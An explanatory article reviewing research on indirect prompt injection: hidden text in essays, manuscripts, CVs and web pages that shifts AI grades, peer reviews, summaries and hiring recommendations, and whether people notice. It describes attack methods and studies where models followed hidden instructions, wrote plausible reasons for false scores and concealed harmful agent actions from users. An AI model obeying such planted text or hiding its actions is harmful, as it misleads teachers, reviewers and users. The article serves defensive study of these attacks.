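# Do people notice when hidden instructions have changed an AI's summary or grade?

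## How a document can change what an AI says about it

Indirect prompt injection is a way of steering a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, through the text it processes. Someone places instructions in an essay, a résumé, an email or a web page. When another person later asks a model to summarise, grade or review that material, the model follows the instructions instead of only reading them. Often these are hidden instructions, which a person viewing the document normally does not see, and the standard example is white text on a white page.

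The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early cases mostly involved people typing hostile instructions into a chatbot themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker puts instructions in material that someone else's chatbot will later process. They tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant, which could read the page a user had open in the browser. By placing instructions in parts of the page that the browser did not display, they got it to summarise search results wrongly, slant its political answers, avoid The New York Times as a source and deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize. These demonstrations covered one product in early 2023, and the paper gave no success rates for them. Greshake and colleagues also acknowledged that some answers were "conspicuously false",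 and left it to later user studies to measure how far such answers would deceive people.

### Why models are open to it

Databases had a similar weakness long before language models. If a website passes a visitor's text straight to its database, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that no such fix exists for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from other text. The article gives the example of a recruiter's system that sends a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV. If the CV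 contains a hidden request for approval, the model receives it in the same stream of tokens as the recruiter's instruction.

Developers tag each part of the text a model reads to show whether it came from the user, the model itself or an outside source such as a web page. Training is supposed to make the model follow the user's instructions and use outside sources only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these distinctions survive inside the model. They put identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then took messages written in the style of a user and tagged them as outside material. Across four models, the classifier still gave a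 76–88% probability that the messages came from the user, which means their style outweighed their tags.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether this affected behaviour, by making 1,000 attempts to get an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) to leak a file. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the injected command registered least strongly as coming from the user, and in 70% where it registered most strongly. The classifier work covered only mid-sized models, so the largest ones may differ.

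Some researchers have tried changing the model's design. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found no dedicated mechanism for separating the two in any of the nine models it examined. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes one. An ordinary model converts a word into the same string of numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to a document. ASIDE rotates the numbers for document words, so that the two differ from the start. Models with this change were better at separating instructions from data, even without special safety training. Still, Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that prompt injection is not a problem you solve and move on from.

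However, *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found in roughly 40,000 grading trials that injections had negligible effects on most leading models. Some injections did work on Gemini 3 Pro, and older, smaller models were easily influenced.

### What the person sees and what the model receives

A person sees a document as software displays it, but a model often receives something else. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the company's documentation for its Claude models, the system sends the model a picture of each page together with the text extracted from it. White text on a white background is invisible in the picture but can remain in the extracted text, because extraction generally ignores colour. Web pages also come with text that visitors don't see, such as programmers' comments, metadata for search engines, and headers that the server sends before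 the page.

The format in which a model receives a web page affects how often it follows instructions injected into the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 100 injections from real websites and had 13 models summarise the pages, giving them each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, but in 1.1% with a structured snapshot, which keeps clues about what the page displays. This is probably because plain text removes those clues, so a hidden line looks like any other sentence. The rate was also 1.1% with the page's full code, but a fifth of those runs failed, mainly because the pages were too long for some models, so the snapshot is the more reliable comparison.

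### One essay and four places to notice

A student adds a hidden line asking for a top mark to an exam essay and uploads the file to the course platform. The teacher downloads it and gives it to a chatbot along with the marking criteria and a sample answer. The chatbot returns a mark out of 12 and a short comment. *When AI Is Fooled* (2025) sets up this situation using real exam answers from a university in Hong Kong. Larger systems work the same way. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues tested models on essays from Estonia's trial national exams, sending each model the rubric and the essay as a single input. They propose that teachers or trained assessors keep responsibility for the final score.

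Suppose the essay would have earned a 5 without the hidden line and earns a 9 with it. The 5 is the clean output, which is what the same model would have said about the same document with the injection removed. The 9 and its comment are a manipulated output, which is one that differs from the clean output. The teacher sees only the 9. A surprising mark is not alarming in itself, since people disagree about essays too. Karjus and colleagues report that 8.5% of the essays in Estonia's 2024 upper secondary exam needed a third assessment, which the rules require when two assessors differ by more than 30%.

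Someone could catch the problem in four places: the document, the output, the log of what the model did, and the pattern over many outputs. A teacher who selects all the text in the document or pastes it into a plain editor may well find the extra line, but has no reason to try if the page looks normal.

Most users look only at the output. A visible trace is anything in the output that could reveal the manipulation to a reader, such as reasons that do not fit the score. Concealment is when the output achieves the attacker's aim without a visible trace. In pilot tests for *When AI Is Fooled*, some models wrote that the grade met a limit "as you requested", though the teacher had requested no limit, and others gave reasons unrelated to the high mark they awarded. The researchers then refined the injections, so these early results are not a reliable measure of how often a determined student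 would leave a trace.

The log records what went into the model and what the model did with it. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the full input and output. For a single essay, such a log is short and the hidden line appears in it as ordinary text, but a teacher using a chat window typically sees the attached file's name, not the text the system extracted. An agent's log can cover many steps and tools, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

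Many outputs together can show a pattern even when each one looks fine alone. An exam board might find that the model gave top marks to a few weak writers, or that the model and the human assessors disagree on the same few scripts. Someone who asks for one summary of one web page has nothing to compare it with.

The notice rate is the share of manipulated outputs that a human reader recognises as suspicious. The false alarm rate is the share of clean outputs or documents that someone wrongly treats as manipulated. A high notice rate is not enough on its own, because a teacher who distrusts every mark would catch every manipulation but get no use from the model. The more common danger is probably automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *When AI Is Fooled* predicts that teachers will check less as the model's assessments grow more plausible, especially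 when they have many essays to mark. Its experiments measured models and did not observe teachers, so they did not test this prediction.

### Which effects a reader could see

The knowledge a reader needs to catch a manipulation depends on what the injection changes. Anyone can spot off-task text, such as a string of random numbers in place of an essay grade. A false fact is harder to catch because the reader has to already know the truth or look it up. Most people would doubt a chatbot's claim that Einstein never won a Nobel Prize, but few could catch a wrong figure from page 40 of a contract they had asked the model to read for them.

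When hidden instructions change a score, there may be no fact for the teacher to check. The teacher has to judge the essay independently, which is the work the model was supposed to save. If the model's comment doesn't match the score, that may help the teacher notice the change. But if the model has also adjusted its reasons, the teacher sees a 9 with a plausible explanation.

Omissions are even harder to notice because the output contains no evidence of them. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues built, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An instruction injected into a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Every sentence in the summary can be accurate, so the user would discover the omission only by checking the inbox.

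The hardest change to notice is a slight slant, such as a warmer adjective for one product or a paper's weakness mentioned late and briefly. Either could appear in an honest summary, so a reader may need to see the output produced without the hidden instructions, or a large number of outputs, to notice any difference. This ranking is rough, because a large change of one kind can be easier to notice than a small change of another. For example, a teacher who has read a nearly blank script will question a top mark sooner than a subtle factual error.

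Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply contained no clue that it had done so. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for this kind of single-turn attack, not an estimate of how often it happens. An automated judge decided whether a reply contained a clue, so the competition is good evidence that models can produce replies with no obvious trace of an attack, but only indirect evidence about whether a human reader would have noticed the attack.

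### How common hidden instructions are

The best count for the open web comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known injection phrases. They added finds from two services that scan internet servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. Page authors had hidden others by means such as colour or size, which brings the share invisible to visitors to 87%.

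That is only about one page in 124,000 across the whole crawl. The true number is higher, because the search missed unfamiliar wording, other languages and anything behind a login. Few of the injections were designed to cause distortions that a reader would struggle to notice. More than half were meant to disrupt the model's work, mostly by making it produce garbage, and many others were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material. About 1,500, a tenth of the total, were meant to improve someone's reputation, including 502 designed to elicit positive reviews and 48 that promoted a job candidate.

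Another 2,500 or so asked any AI that read them to reveal itself, often by including a particular phrase in its reply. Teachers and conference organisers do the same with a planted marker, a harmless phrase that they make an AI insert to show that someone has copied its output.

In Khodayari and colleagues' summarising test, the commercial models followed the injection in 0.6% of runs and pointed it out in 25%. A few runs failed, and in about 70% the models did neither. This outcome is close to silent resistance, in which a model ignores an injected instruction and gives the user a sound summary, but does not mention that the page contained an attempt to change it.

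The survey also shows that false alarms can outnumber real injections when injections are rare. The phrase search flagged 20,350 pages in the crawl, but only 9,676 of them held a real injection. The innocent matches included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They made up more than half of the flagged pages, even though the search flagged only roughly one in 110,000 clean pages. Google had the same problem in its own scan of the public web, which it reported in April 2026. It found mostly unsophisticated attempts, though the number in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

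Hidden instructions are more common than web averages suggest where a person stands to gain directly from a model's verdict. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes them in research papers, and Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that at least 1% of résumés on one hiring platform contain them.

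## Three views on whether people will notice

People who run exams, conferences and AI companies disagree about what protects a decision from hidden instructions. Some rely on a responsible human reader. Security researchers reply that the AI's output gives such a reader too little information. Others point out that good models now ignore most simple injections, so there is less to notice. All three views rest on rules, reasoning and tests of models. This evidence is indirect, because none of the works presenting these views measured how often ordinary readers recognise a manipulated output.

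### A responsible human reader

Machine learning conferences have worked out this position in the most detail. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set two policies for its 2026 reviewers. Policy A bans language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B lets reviewers give the paper to a model that does not train on it, ask about unfamiliar concepts, look for related work and polish the finished review. They may not ask the model to summarise the paper, judge its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review. Under both policies, reviewers must read the whole body of the paper and are fully responsible for everything in the review, whatever AI tools they used.

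The conference chose two policies because its community was split, as the organisers explained in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). In a survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy, though only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied. The organisers' top priority was to stop reviewers from delegating the evaluation of papers to a model, so they left summaries out of Policy B even though summaries were popular with reviewers.

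Policy B can protect a review from hidden instructions, such as a request for praise, even if the reviewer notices nothing. In ICML's sample workflow, reviewers write down their summary, criticisms and overall judgement outside the AI tool, and only then use the model to polish the text. The hidden instructions therefore can't shape their opinion, whereas reviewers who start from a glowing AI summary are protected only if they realise something is wrong with it. This protection depends on reviewers following the rules, and Agarwal and colleagues accepted that they could not realistically enforce every part. ICML's organisers later reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they had caught 506 reviewers using a model after agreeing not to.

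ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, applied the same principle to injections for its 2026 meeting. If a hidden instruction leads to a positive AI-written review, ICLR treats the result as collusion and holds both the author and the reviewer accountable. The reviewer is responsible for the review even if they didn't know about the instruction. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires reviewers who use a model to submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. A substantial mismatch between the assessment and the final review counts as misrepresentation. Senior organisers can therefore compare the final review with an assessment the reviewer wrote unaided.

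*When AI Is Fooled* recommends that teachers stay involved in grading, apply their own judgement and cross-check the model's output, especially when a grade has academic consequences. It helps that teachers know what the course covered and how the student usually writes, and can reread the essay or talk to the student if a mark looks odd.

Responsibility gives people a reason to check, but it doesn't help them see a manipulation. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, raised a related objection to planted markers at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. Atito argued in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that reviewers get too much blame because they are "the visible point of failure".

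### An output that tells the reader too little

Security researchers emphasize that users usually see only the agent's final response. Dziemian and colleagues add that a manipulated model may invent a plausible explanation for its actions. The model's written reasoning is as hard to inspect as its log, and the leading companies typically do not show users the raw version. An attack can therefore stay hidden even when a full record of it exists.

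Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that users "cannot protect themselves from an attack they can't see." Dziemian places the responsibility on the laboratories that build models, the companies that deploy them and the researchers who test them. The article was written for Gray Swan, which sells such testing, as well as monitoring, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The underlying paper also had co-authors from government institutes and several AI laboratories. It recommended limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text from controlling its actions, so that safety depends less on the user's attention.

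Some successful attacks show up in the response. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, divided the attack success rate into covert and overt. Suppose a user asks an agent what he spent in March, and a hidden instruction in a transaction record makes the agent change his password. The success is overt if the reply gives the total and mentions the new password, and covert, which is the same as concealment, if it gives only the total. An overt success only gives the user a chance to notice. Lee and colleagues used an AI judge to classify the responses and checked it against human labels, but they did not test whether users would notice.

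The argument is strongest for agents and needs some adjustment for grades. An agent can do harm where the user isn't looking and leave it out of the reply. A wrong grade appears in the reply itself, so the teacher sees the 9 but not the reason for it. She can reread the essay, whereas the man who asked about his spending has no reason to check his password. But he will find out the next time he tries to log in, while the teacher may never learn that the 9 was wrong.

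### Models that ignore the instruction

If the model ignores the injection, the teacher gets a sound grade whether or not she would have noticed a bad one. Wanjura and colleagues concluded from their grading trials that leading models largely resist simple injections and that the choice of model matters. Choosing a model also has a practical advantage over training teachers, because a university can do it once for every course, while training has to work for each teacher, even when she is tired from marking.

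The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's bolder claim that Claude Opus 5 is nearly immune to prompt injection in the company's own software. The site contrasted this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

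Part of the protection comes from outside the model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks, describes safeguards that inspect incoming material, such as a web page, before the model acts on it. In the strictest setting, a separate classifier also blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic warned that tests using a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it also tested the model against attackers who adapt.

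A model that ignores every planted instruction could still act on a planted falsehood. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a study from Amazon, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) describe a buyer who cites a false refund policy in the evidence for a dispute. The agent still resolves the dispute, as the user asked, but pays too much. The researchers count this as indirect prompt injection, even if the text contains no instruction, because the buyer has no authority to decide the refund policy. By the same reasoning, a false statement about the marking rules in a student's essay is an attack, but an ordinary factual error is not. Zhang and colleagues found that defences tested only against planted instructions can look more complete than they are. Their experiments did not include Opus 5, so they don't show how well the newest safeguards handle false claims.

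### Where the views are compatible

The number of manipulated outputs that people accept depends on how often someone plants an injection, how often the model follows it, and how often a reader catches the result. Better models follow fewer injections. Conferences and schools hope readers will catch the manipulated outputs that remain, but security researchers doubt they can. It is quite possible that leading models rarely follow simple injections, that those that succeed are hard to notice, and that reviewers should still be held responsible for their reviews.

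Many of the people and organisations involved already combine these ideas. According to its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML can reject all of an author's submissions over a single injection, even if the co-authors did not know about it. For papers that allow AI, ICML also assigns some reviewers under each policy and monitors differences between the two groups' scores. That comparison might reveal a shift that no single reviewer could see, although ICML designed it to study AI use in general. *When AI Is Fooled* recommends both software that neutralises hidden instructions and checks by teachers. Anthropic has its own safeguards but has also told users of Cowork, an agent that can work with their files, to watch for suspicious actions, as Security Boulevard reported in *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026).

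The disagreement is sharper when money and time are short, because a university may then have to choose between training its teachers, paying for a better model and buying software that scans submissions. The best choice depends on six questions.

### The disputed questions

Researchers don't need human readers to study whether manipulated outputs carry visible traces. They can compare each manipulated output with the clean output for the same document. If the reasons often contradict the score, or the response often mentions the injected request, the security researchers have overstated their case. If the reasons usually fit the false score, that would be a reason not to rely on teachers to notice manipulation from the output alone.

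An experiment could test whether people see the traces that exist by giving readers a mixture of clean and manipulated outputs without saying which is which. If readers flagged both kinds about equally often, that would be strong evidence against relying on human review of outputs. If they caught most manipulations with few false alarms, that would be evidence against the claim that outputs contain too little information for readers to detect manipulation. General distrust of AI may not be enough to protect readers. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown with user reviews, participants largely said they trusted the reviews more, but the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as they ranked it so. The study used ordinary summaries, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden instructions.

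An expert who reads the whole essay or paper can judge it independently, but one who only checks whether the model's comments sound reasonable may do no better than a novice. If experts and novices given the same outputs and time were equally unlikely to notice a change, the case for relying on qualified reviewers would be much weaker. A large advantage for experts would support human review in universities and journals, but it would not help someone who asks for a summary because the subject is unfamiliar.

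The three views depend partly on whether models resist injections and whether they report them. Resistance reduces the number of manipulated outputs, while reporting alerts the reader to the attempt. If a model resists an injection without reporting it, the teacher gets a correct grade but no reason to inspect the student's next essay. The case for relying on models would be weaker if leading ones often followed injections tailored to the task, or if schools and employers mostly used cheaper models that resist poorly. Reliable warnings would weaken the claim that outputs give readers too little information, at least for attempts the model recognises.

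Checking the document may work better than checking the output. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility may be a useful warning sign, since software can search for text that a page does not display. People can sometimes find hidden text too. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that he sometimes converts papers from PDF to Word, which made some of the organisers' hidden prompts visible. If checking documents catches far more than reading outputs carefully, conferences and schools should not rely on readers to spot a suspicious review or grade. But a search for invisible text would miss a false refund policy written in plain view, and it would be a poor substitute for reading if it flagged too many harmless files.

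How high the notice rate needs to be for a given decision is partly a question of values. A manipulated exam grade can deprive another student of a university place, which is more serious than the evening a manipulated restaurant recommendation may spoil, and the law may require human oversight of grading decisions like this. Scale also matters, because even a low attack success rate is a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day, as Dziemian and colleagues point out. Two people could therefore agree on the notice rate and still disagree about whether it is high enough to let an AI help with grading.

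## Whether altered grades, reviews and hiring advice give themselves away

Researchers have looked for visible traces, such as a harsh comment beside a high mark, by having models judge the same exam answers, papers and CVs with and without an injection. The results show what manipulated outputs contain, but they are only indirect evidence about whether people notice, because no study in this section tested the outputs on unsuspecting teachers, reviewers or recruiters. Most of the models also date from 2024 and 2025, and Wanjura and colleagues' grading trials suggest that many leading models now ignore simple injections.

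### Grades and the reasons given for them

The most detailed evidence on grades comes from *When AI Is Fooled*. The researchers used 32 real answers to an exam question that asked students to analyse the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats facing a chain of wellness centres in Singapore. Six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot) graded the answers, using the default public settings of August 2025. On the 12-point scale, marks below 4 were fails, 4–5 was satisfactory, 6–8 was good, and 9 or more was the top band. The chatbots first graded the answers unaltered, and then the researchers added hidden instructions that aimed for either a pass or a top mark, making about 500 runs in all.

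When a chatbot graded one answer at a time, every injection achieved its target grade. Depending on the chatbot, marks rose by an average of 1.4 to 2.3 points with injections meant to secure a pass and 3.8 to 5.6 points with those meant to secure the top band. When a chatbot graded the whole set in one conversation, top-band injections raised marks by only 0.4 to 2.0 points and succeeded in 9–63% of cases. Chatbots were already more lenient with batches, and four of the six failed nobody in a batch without injections, which may have left less room for marks to rise.

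Members of the research team then rated how well the reasons fitted the grade, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They did not consider whether the grade was right for the essay. These are their ratings for answers that the chatbots graded one at a time:

| Chatbot | Clean | Fail to pass | Fail to top | Satisfactory to top | Good to top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
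| Gemini | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Grok | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Copilot | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 24 ratings for manipulated grades, 19 were a 4 or a 5, so the reasons usually fitted the false mark.

Copilot's comments on one failing answer show how this can happen. Without an injection, Copilot gave the answer a 3, citing incomplete analysis, poor structure and basic language. With an injection meant to secure a pass, it gave a 4 and added that the student showed some initial understanding. With one meant to secure the top band, it gave a 9 and wrote that the answer addressed the key points but could be clearer and more complete. The comments mention much the same faults and differ mainly in emphasis. A teacher who saw only the last one would take it for ordinary feedback on a strong answer.

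DeepSeek also gave this answer a 9, but called the analysis "critically underdeveloped", poorly structured and full of language errors. A teacher who reads that comment should question the grade. Grok gave a 9 to an answer it described as incomplete, unstructured and marred by language errors. The raters scored Grok's fit at 3, although the paper's text cites the same output as an example of low or very low consistency. Grok's comment is only slightly harsher than Copilot's, so even people looking for a mismatch may disagree about what counts as one.

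Raters gave all six chatbots a 5 when the injection raised a good answer to the top band. In one case, Copilot raised an answer from 6 to 9. Its comment without the injection mentioned relevant ideas but a lack of clarity and completeness, while its comment with the injection praised the coverage and suggested improvements to language and structure. The smaller change left no mismatch for the raters to find. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rise from fail to pass was also small and produced the two lowest ratings. A good answer probably helps because it has real strengths for the model to cite. If so, mismatches are most likely when the answer is bad, which is also when a teacher could catch the problem by skimming the essay.

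A mismatch is also poor evidence of tampering when a chatbot grades a batch. The raters judged each batch by its whole set of explanations and the spread of grades. Perplexity and Copilot scored only 3 on clean batches. Copilot fell to 1 when the batch contained an injection, and several batches had duplicated justifications, which an attentive teacher might notice. But DeepSeek and Grok scored 4 on clean batches and 5 on manipulated ones. A teacher who treated a mismatch as a warning would therefore have suspected some clean batches and trusted some manipulated ones.

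These ratings don't measure how often people would notice the manipulation. They cover one exam question, and the raters belonged to the research team. The team had also refined its injections in pilot tests, so a student's first attempt might leave more traces.

The size of a grade increase could be a clue. Karjus and colleagues added an injection to Estonian exam essays and graded them with a prompt that had no protection against it. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with individual gains from 2 to 16. A 16-point gain should be obvious to anyone who reads the essay. The average gain is less obvious, even with a second assessor. If a third assessment were required only when the two assessors' scores differed by more than 30% of the scale, or about 8 points, the average gain would not be enough to trigger one.

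### Reviews that criticise the same things

A peer review is longer than an exam comment and usually lists several strengths and weaknesses, so it gives a model more chances to contradict its own score. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, each with and without a hidden request for a positive review. With the request, the average score rose from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10.

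To compare the reviews' contents, the researchers reduced each strength and weakness to a short label and sorted the labels into themes such as novelty and clarity. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical. Between clean and manipulated reviews, it was 0.0003 for strengths and 0.0010 for weaknesses. Between human and clean AI reviews, it was 0.031 and 0.043, roughly 100 and 40 times as large. The vocabulary was also nearly the same in clean and manipulated reviews. A reader who expected a manipulated review to leave out the usual kinds of complaint would therefore still find them. However, a theme doesn't show how serious a criticism is, so the model could have softened its objections without changing their topics.

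More specific instructions left more obvious signs. When the injection targeted the score, GPT-5-mini gave a perfect 10 in 30% of cases, which it never did in clean reviews. When it targeted the criticism, the model listed only one weakness in 30% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did these things in 57% and up to 81% of cases, respectively. Recognising these signs takes some knowledge of how the model normally reviews. A conference with thousands of reviews could learn that GPT-5-mini doesn't give 10s, but a reviewer who has used it on two papers probably wouldn't know that.

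*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by much of the same team, found that an injection can raise a paper's score without reducing the criticism in its review. The study tested 12 models on 898 papers and looked at those that had scored below 8 in the clean review. For GPT-4o-mini on NeurIPS papers, the injection raised 96.4% of these scores, but only 35.7% of the reviews contained fewer negative cues. So in at least 60.7% of cases, the score rose but the number of negative cues did not fall.

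Negative cues can also fall when a model resists the injection, so a reader could not use a shorter list of complaints to tell which model had followed it. On the same set of conference papers, scores rose for only 13% of GPT-5.4's low-scored papers and 10% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, but negative cues fell in 29.5% and 37.5% of their reviews, about as often as in GPT-4o-mini's. Among the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was much less resistant and raised the score for 74–79% of low-scored papers.

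### How a generous baseline hides manipulation

High scores beside a list of weaknesses look normal partly because some models review this way without any injection. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) ran a small pilot with two papers that ICLR had rejected. They copied a hidden prompt from real manuscripts and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each paper with it and five without. One paper's average score was 8.3 without the prompt and 8.7 with it, while the other's was 8 in both cases. Every review listed both strengths and weaknesses, including those where the hidden prompt had told the model to leave out criticism.

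The copied prompt barely changed the scores, but the scores had little room to rise. The team's own, stronger injections raised the average for 26 rejected papers from 7.93 to between 9.0 and 9.8. With one of these injections, GPT-4o gave exactly 9 in 97% of reviews. Someone with hundreds of these reviews would find that uniformity strange, but a reviewer with only one paper would have no way to see it.

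Collu and colleagues consider an "honest-but-lazy" reviewer, who wants to be fair and has no stake in the outcome but doesn't plan to read the paper thoroughly. This reviewer relies almost entirely on the model's output, sometimes copying parts of it into the review, and would take either an unmanipulated 8 or a manipulated 9 as a sign of a good paper. Automation bias would make the reviewer even less likely to check the output.

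Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, measured the same problem on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Human reviewers gave 43% of their scores on the accepting side of the scale. The models were often far more generous, even though the prompt told them that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of papers. These are the shares of accepting scores for four of the ten models:

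| Reviewer | Clean | With a hidden request for praise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% |

A recommendation to accept from Mistral Medium is almost no evidence of tampering, because the model would recommend acceptance 99 times in 100 without an injection. Even with GPT-5-mini, where the injection had a large effect, one favourable verdict is weak evidence. If 1% of papers contained an injection that always worked, a favourable score from GPT-5-mini would raise the chance that a particular paper was one of them from 1% to about 1.8%. However, a high baseline acceptance rate hides only injections that ask for praise. When Keuper hid a request for a harsh review instead, the share of accepting scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94% to zero, which would surprise anyone used to its reviews.

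The text of the reviews also showed few signs of manipulation. Keuper converted the reviews into lists of numbers that are similar when passages have similar meanings, and found that the injections had little effect on the summaries. The strengths and weaknesses did shift, but a request for praise appeared to move them closer to those in human reviews. By this measure, a reader who compared the AI's arguments with a colleague's might find the manipulated version slightly more normal.

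GPT-5-mini reacted much more strongly in Keuper's experiment than in Zhu and colleagues', probably because the injections and reviewing instructions differed. Reviewing instructions alone can change scores considerably. Zhu and colleagues normally gave the model reference papers for each score. Their published distributions for the ICLR papers imply an average score of about 6.8 with these references, 7.3 without them and 5.8 when they asked for a tough review. Leaving out the references raised scores by more than the general injection did.

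Ordinary editing can have a similar effect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. The experiments are not directly comparable, but a rise of 0.35 could easily have an innocent cause.

Some of the high scores may be deserved. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also found that unaltered papers rejected by ICLR scored above the borderline for acceptance. It suggests this may be because authors often improve a paper after receiving reviews, and because they tend to post only papers they think are strong. The same reasons could apply to the rejected papers in *Publish to Perish*. They explain less of Keuper's result, because Keuper sampled initial submissions at random, whether or not the conference later accepted them.

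Not every model is generous. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, had three older models review 400 papers and told them to be rigorous. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave ICLR papers an average score of 4.38, compared with 5.70 from humans. A hidden request for acceptance raised the model's average by 0.45, which still left it below the human average. So a manipulated score can look unremarkable with a strict model too. To notice the change, a reader would have to know what that model would have given the paper without the hidden request, not just roughly how AI reviewers behave.

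### Hiring letters that argue for the wrong person

A hiring recommendation offers more facts to check than a review score. For *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) invented three applicants for a data science job in Mannheim, Germany. Anika Sharma had a doctorate and research experience, and Michael Chen had a master's degree and relevant internships. Jonas Becker had a business degree with a mediocre grade, had worked as a supermarket cashier and knew basic SQL, a language for querying databases. Wirth tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 model, a standard one and a reasoning one that writes out its thinking before answering. Each had to choose one applicant and write a letter of about 300 words to the head of human resources. Both chose Sharma when the CVs contained no hidden instructions.

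Wirth then hid an instruction in Becker's CV that told the model to choose him. The standard version followed the instruction and wrote that Becker had engaged with Python and data visualisation tools and moved into a technical career. His CV mentions none of this, so a recruiter who opened it would quickly see that the claims were false.

But an invented skill does not prove tampering. In its clean letter, the same model credited Sharma with data visualisation experience that her CV doesn't list either. A recruiter would have less reason to look for that error because it supported the right candidate, but it shows that checking for invented skills can cause false alarms. Invented skills may also be the wrong thing to look for in real applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that over 90% of the hidden text in its two datasets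 added content such as skills, rather than commands. A model that repeats those skills hasn't invented them, but comparing its output with the visible CV would still expose them.

The reasoning version made a better case for Becker. It argued that he was a native German speaker with a business background, so he would fit into the Mannheim office immediately, while Sharma's research was too narrow. Wirth calls this a "cultural fit" argument and considers it more dangerous than the invented skills, because it rests on real facts about Becker that his CV would confirm.

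Wirth goes a little too far in concluding that this model did not falsify anything. According to the letter, both of Becker's rivals have "linguistic and strategic gaps", but Sharma's CV lists fluent German. The advertised job also requires at least a master's degree, which Becker lacks. A recruiter could therefore refute the argument by reading Sharma's CV and the advertisement. But a busy recruiter is most likely to check only the chosen candidate's CV, which would not reveal the problem.

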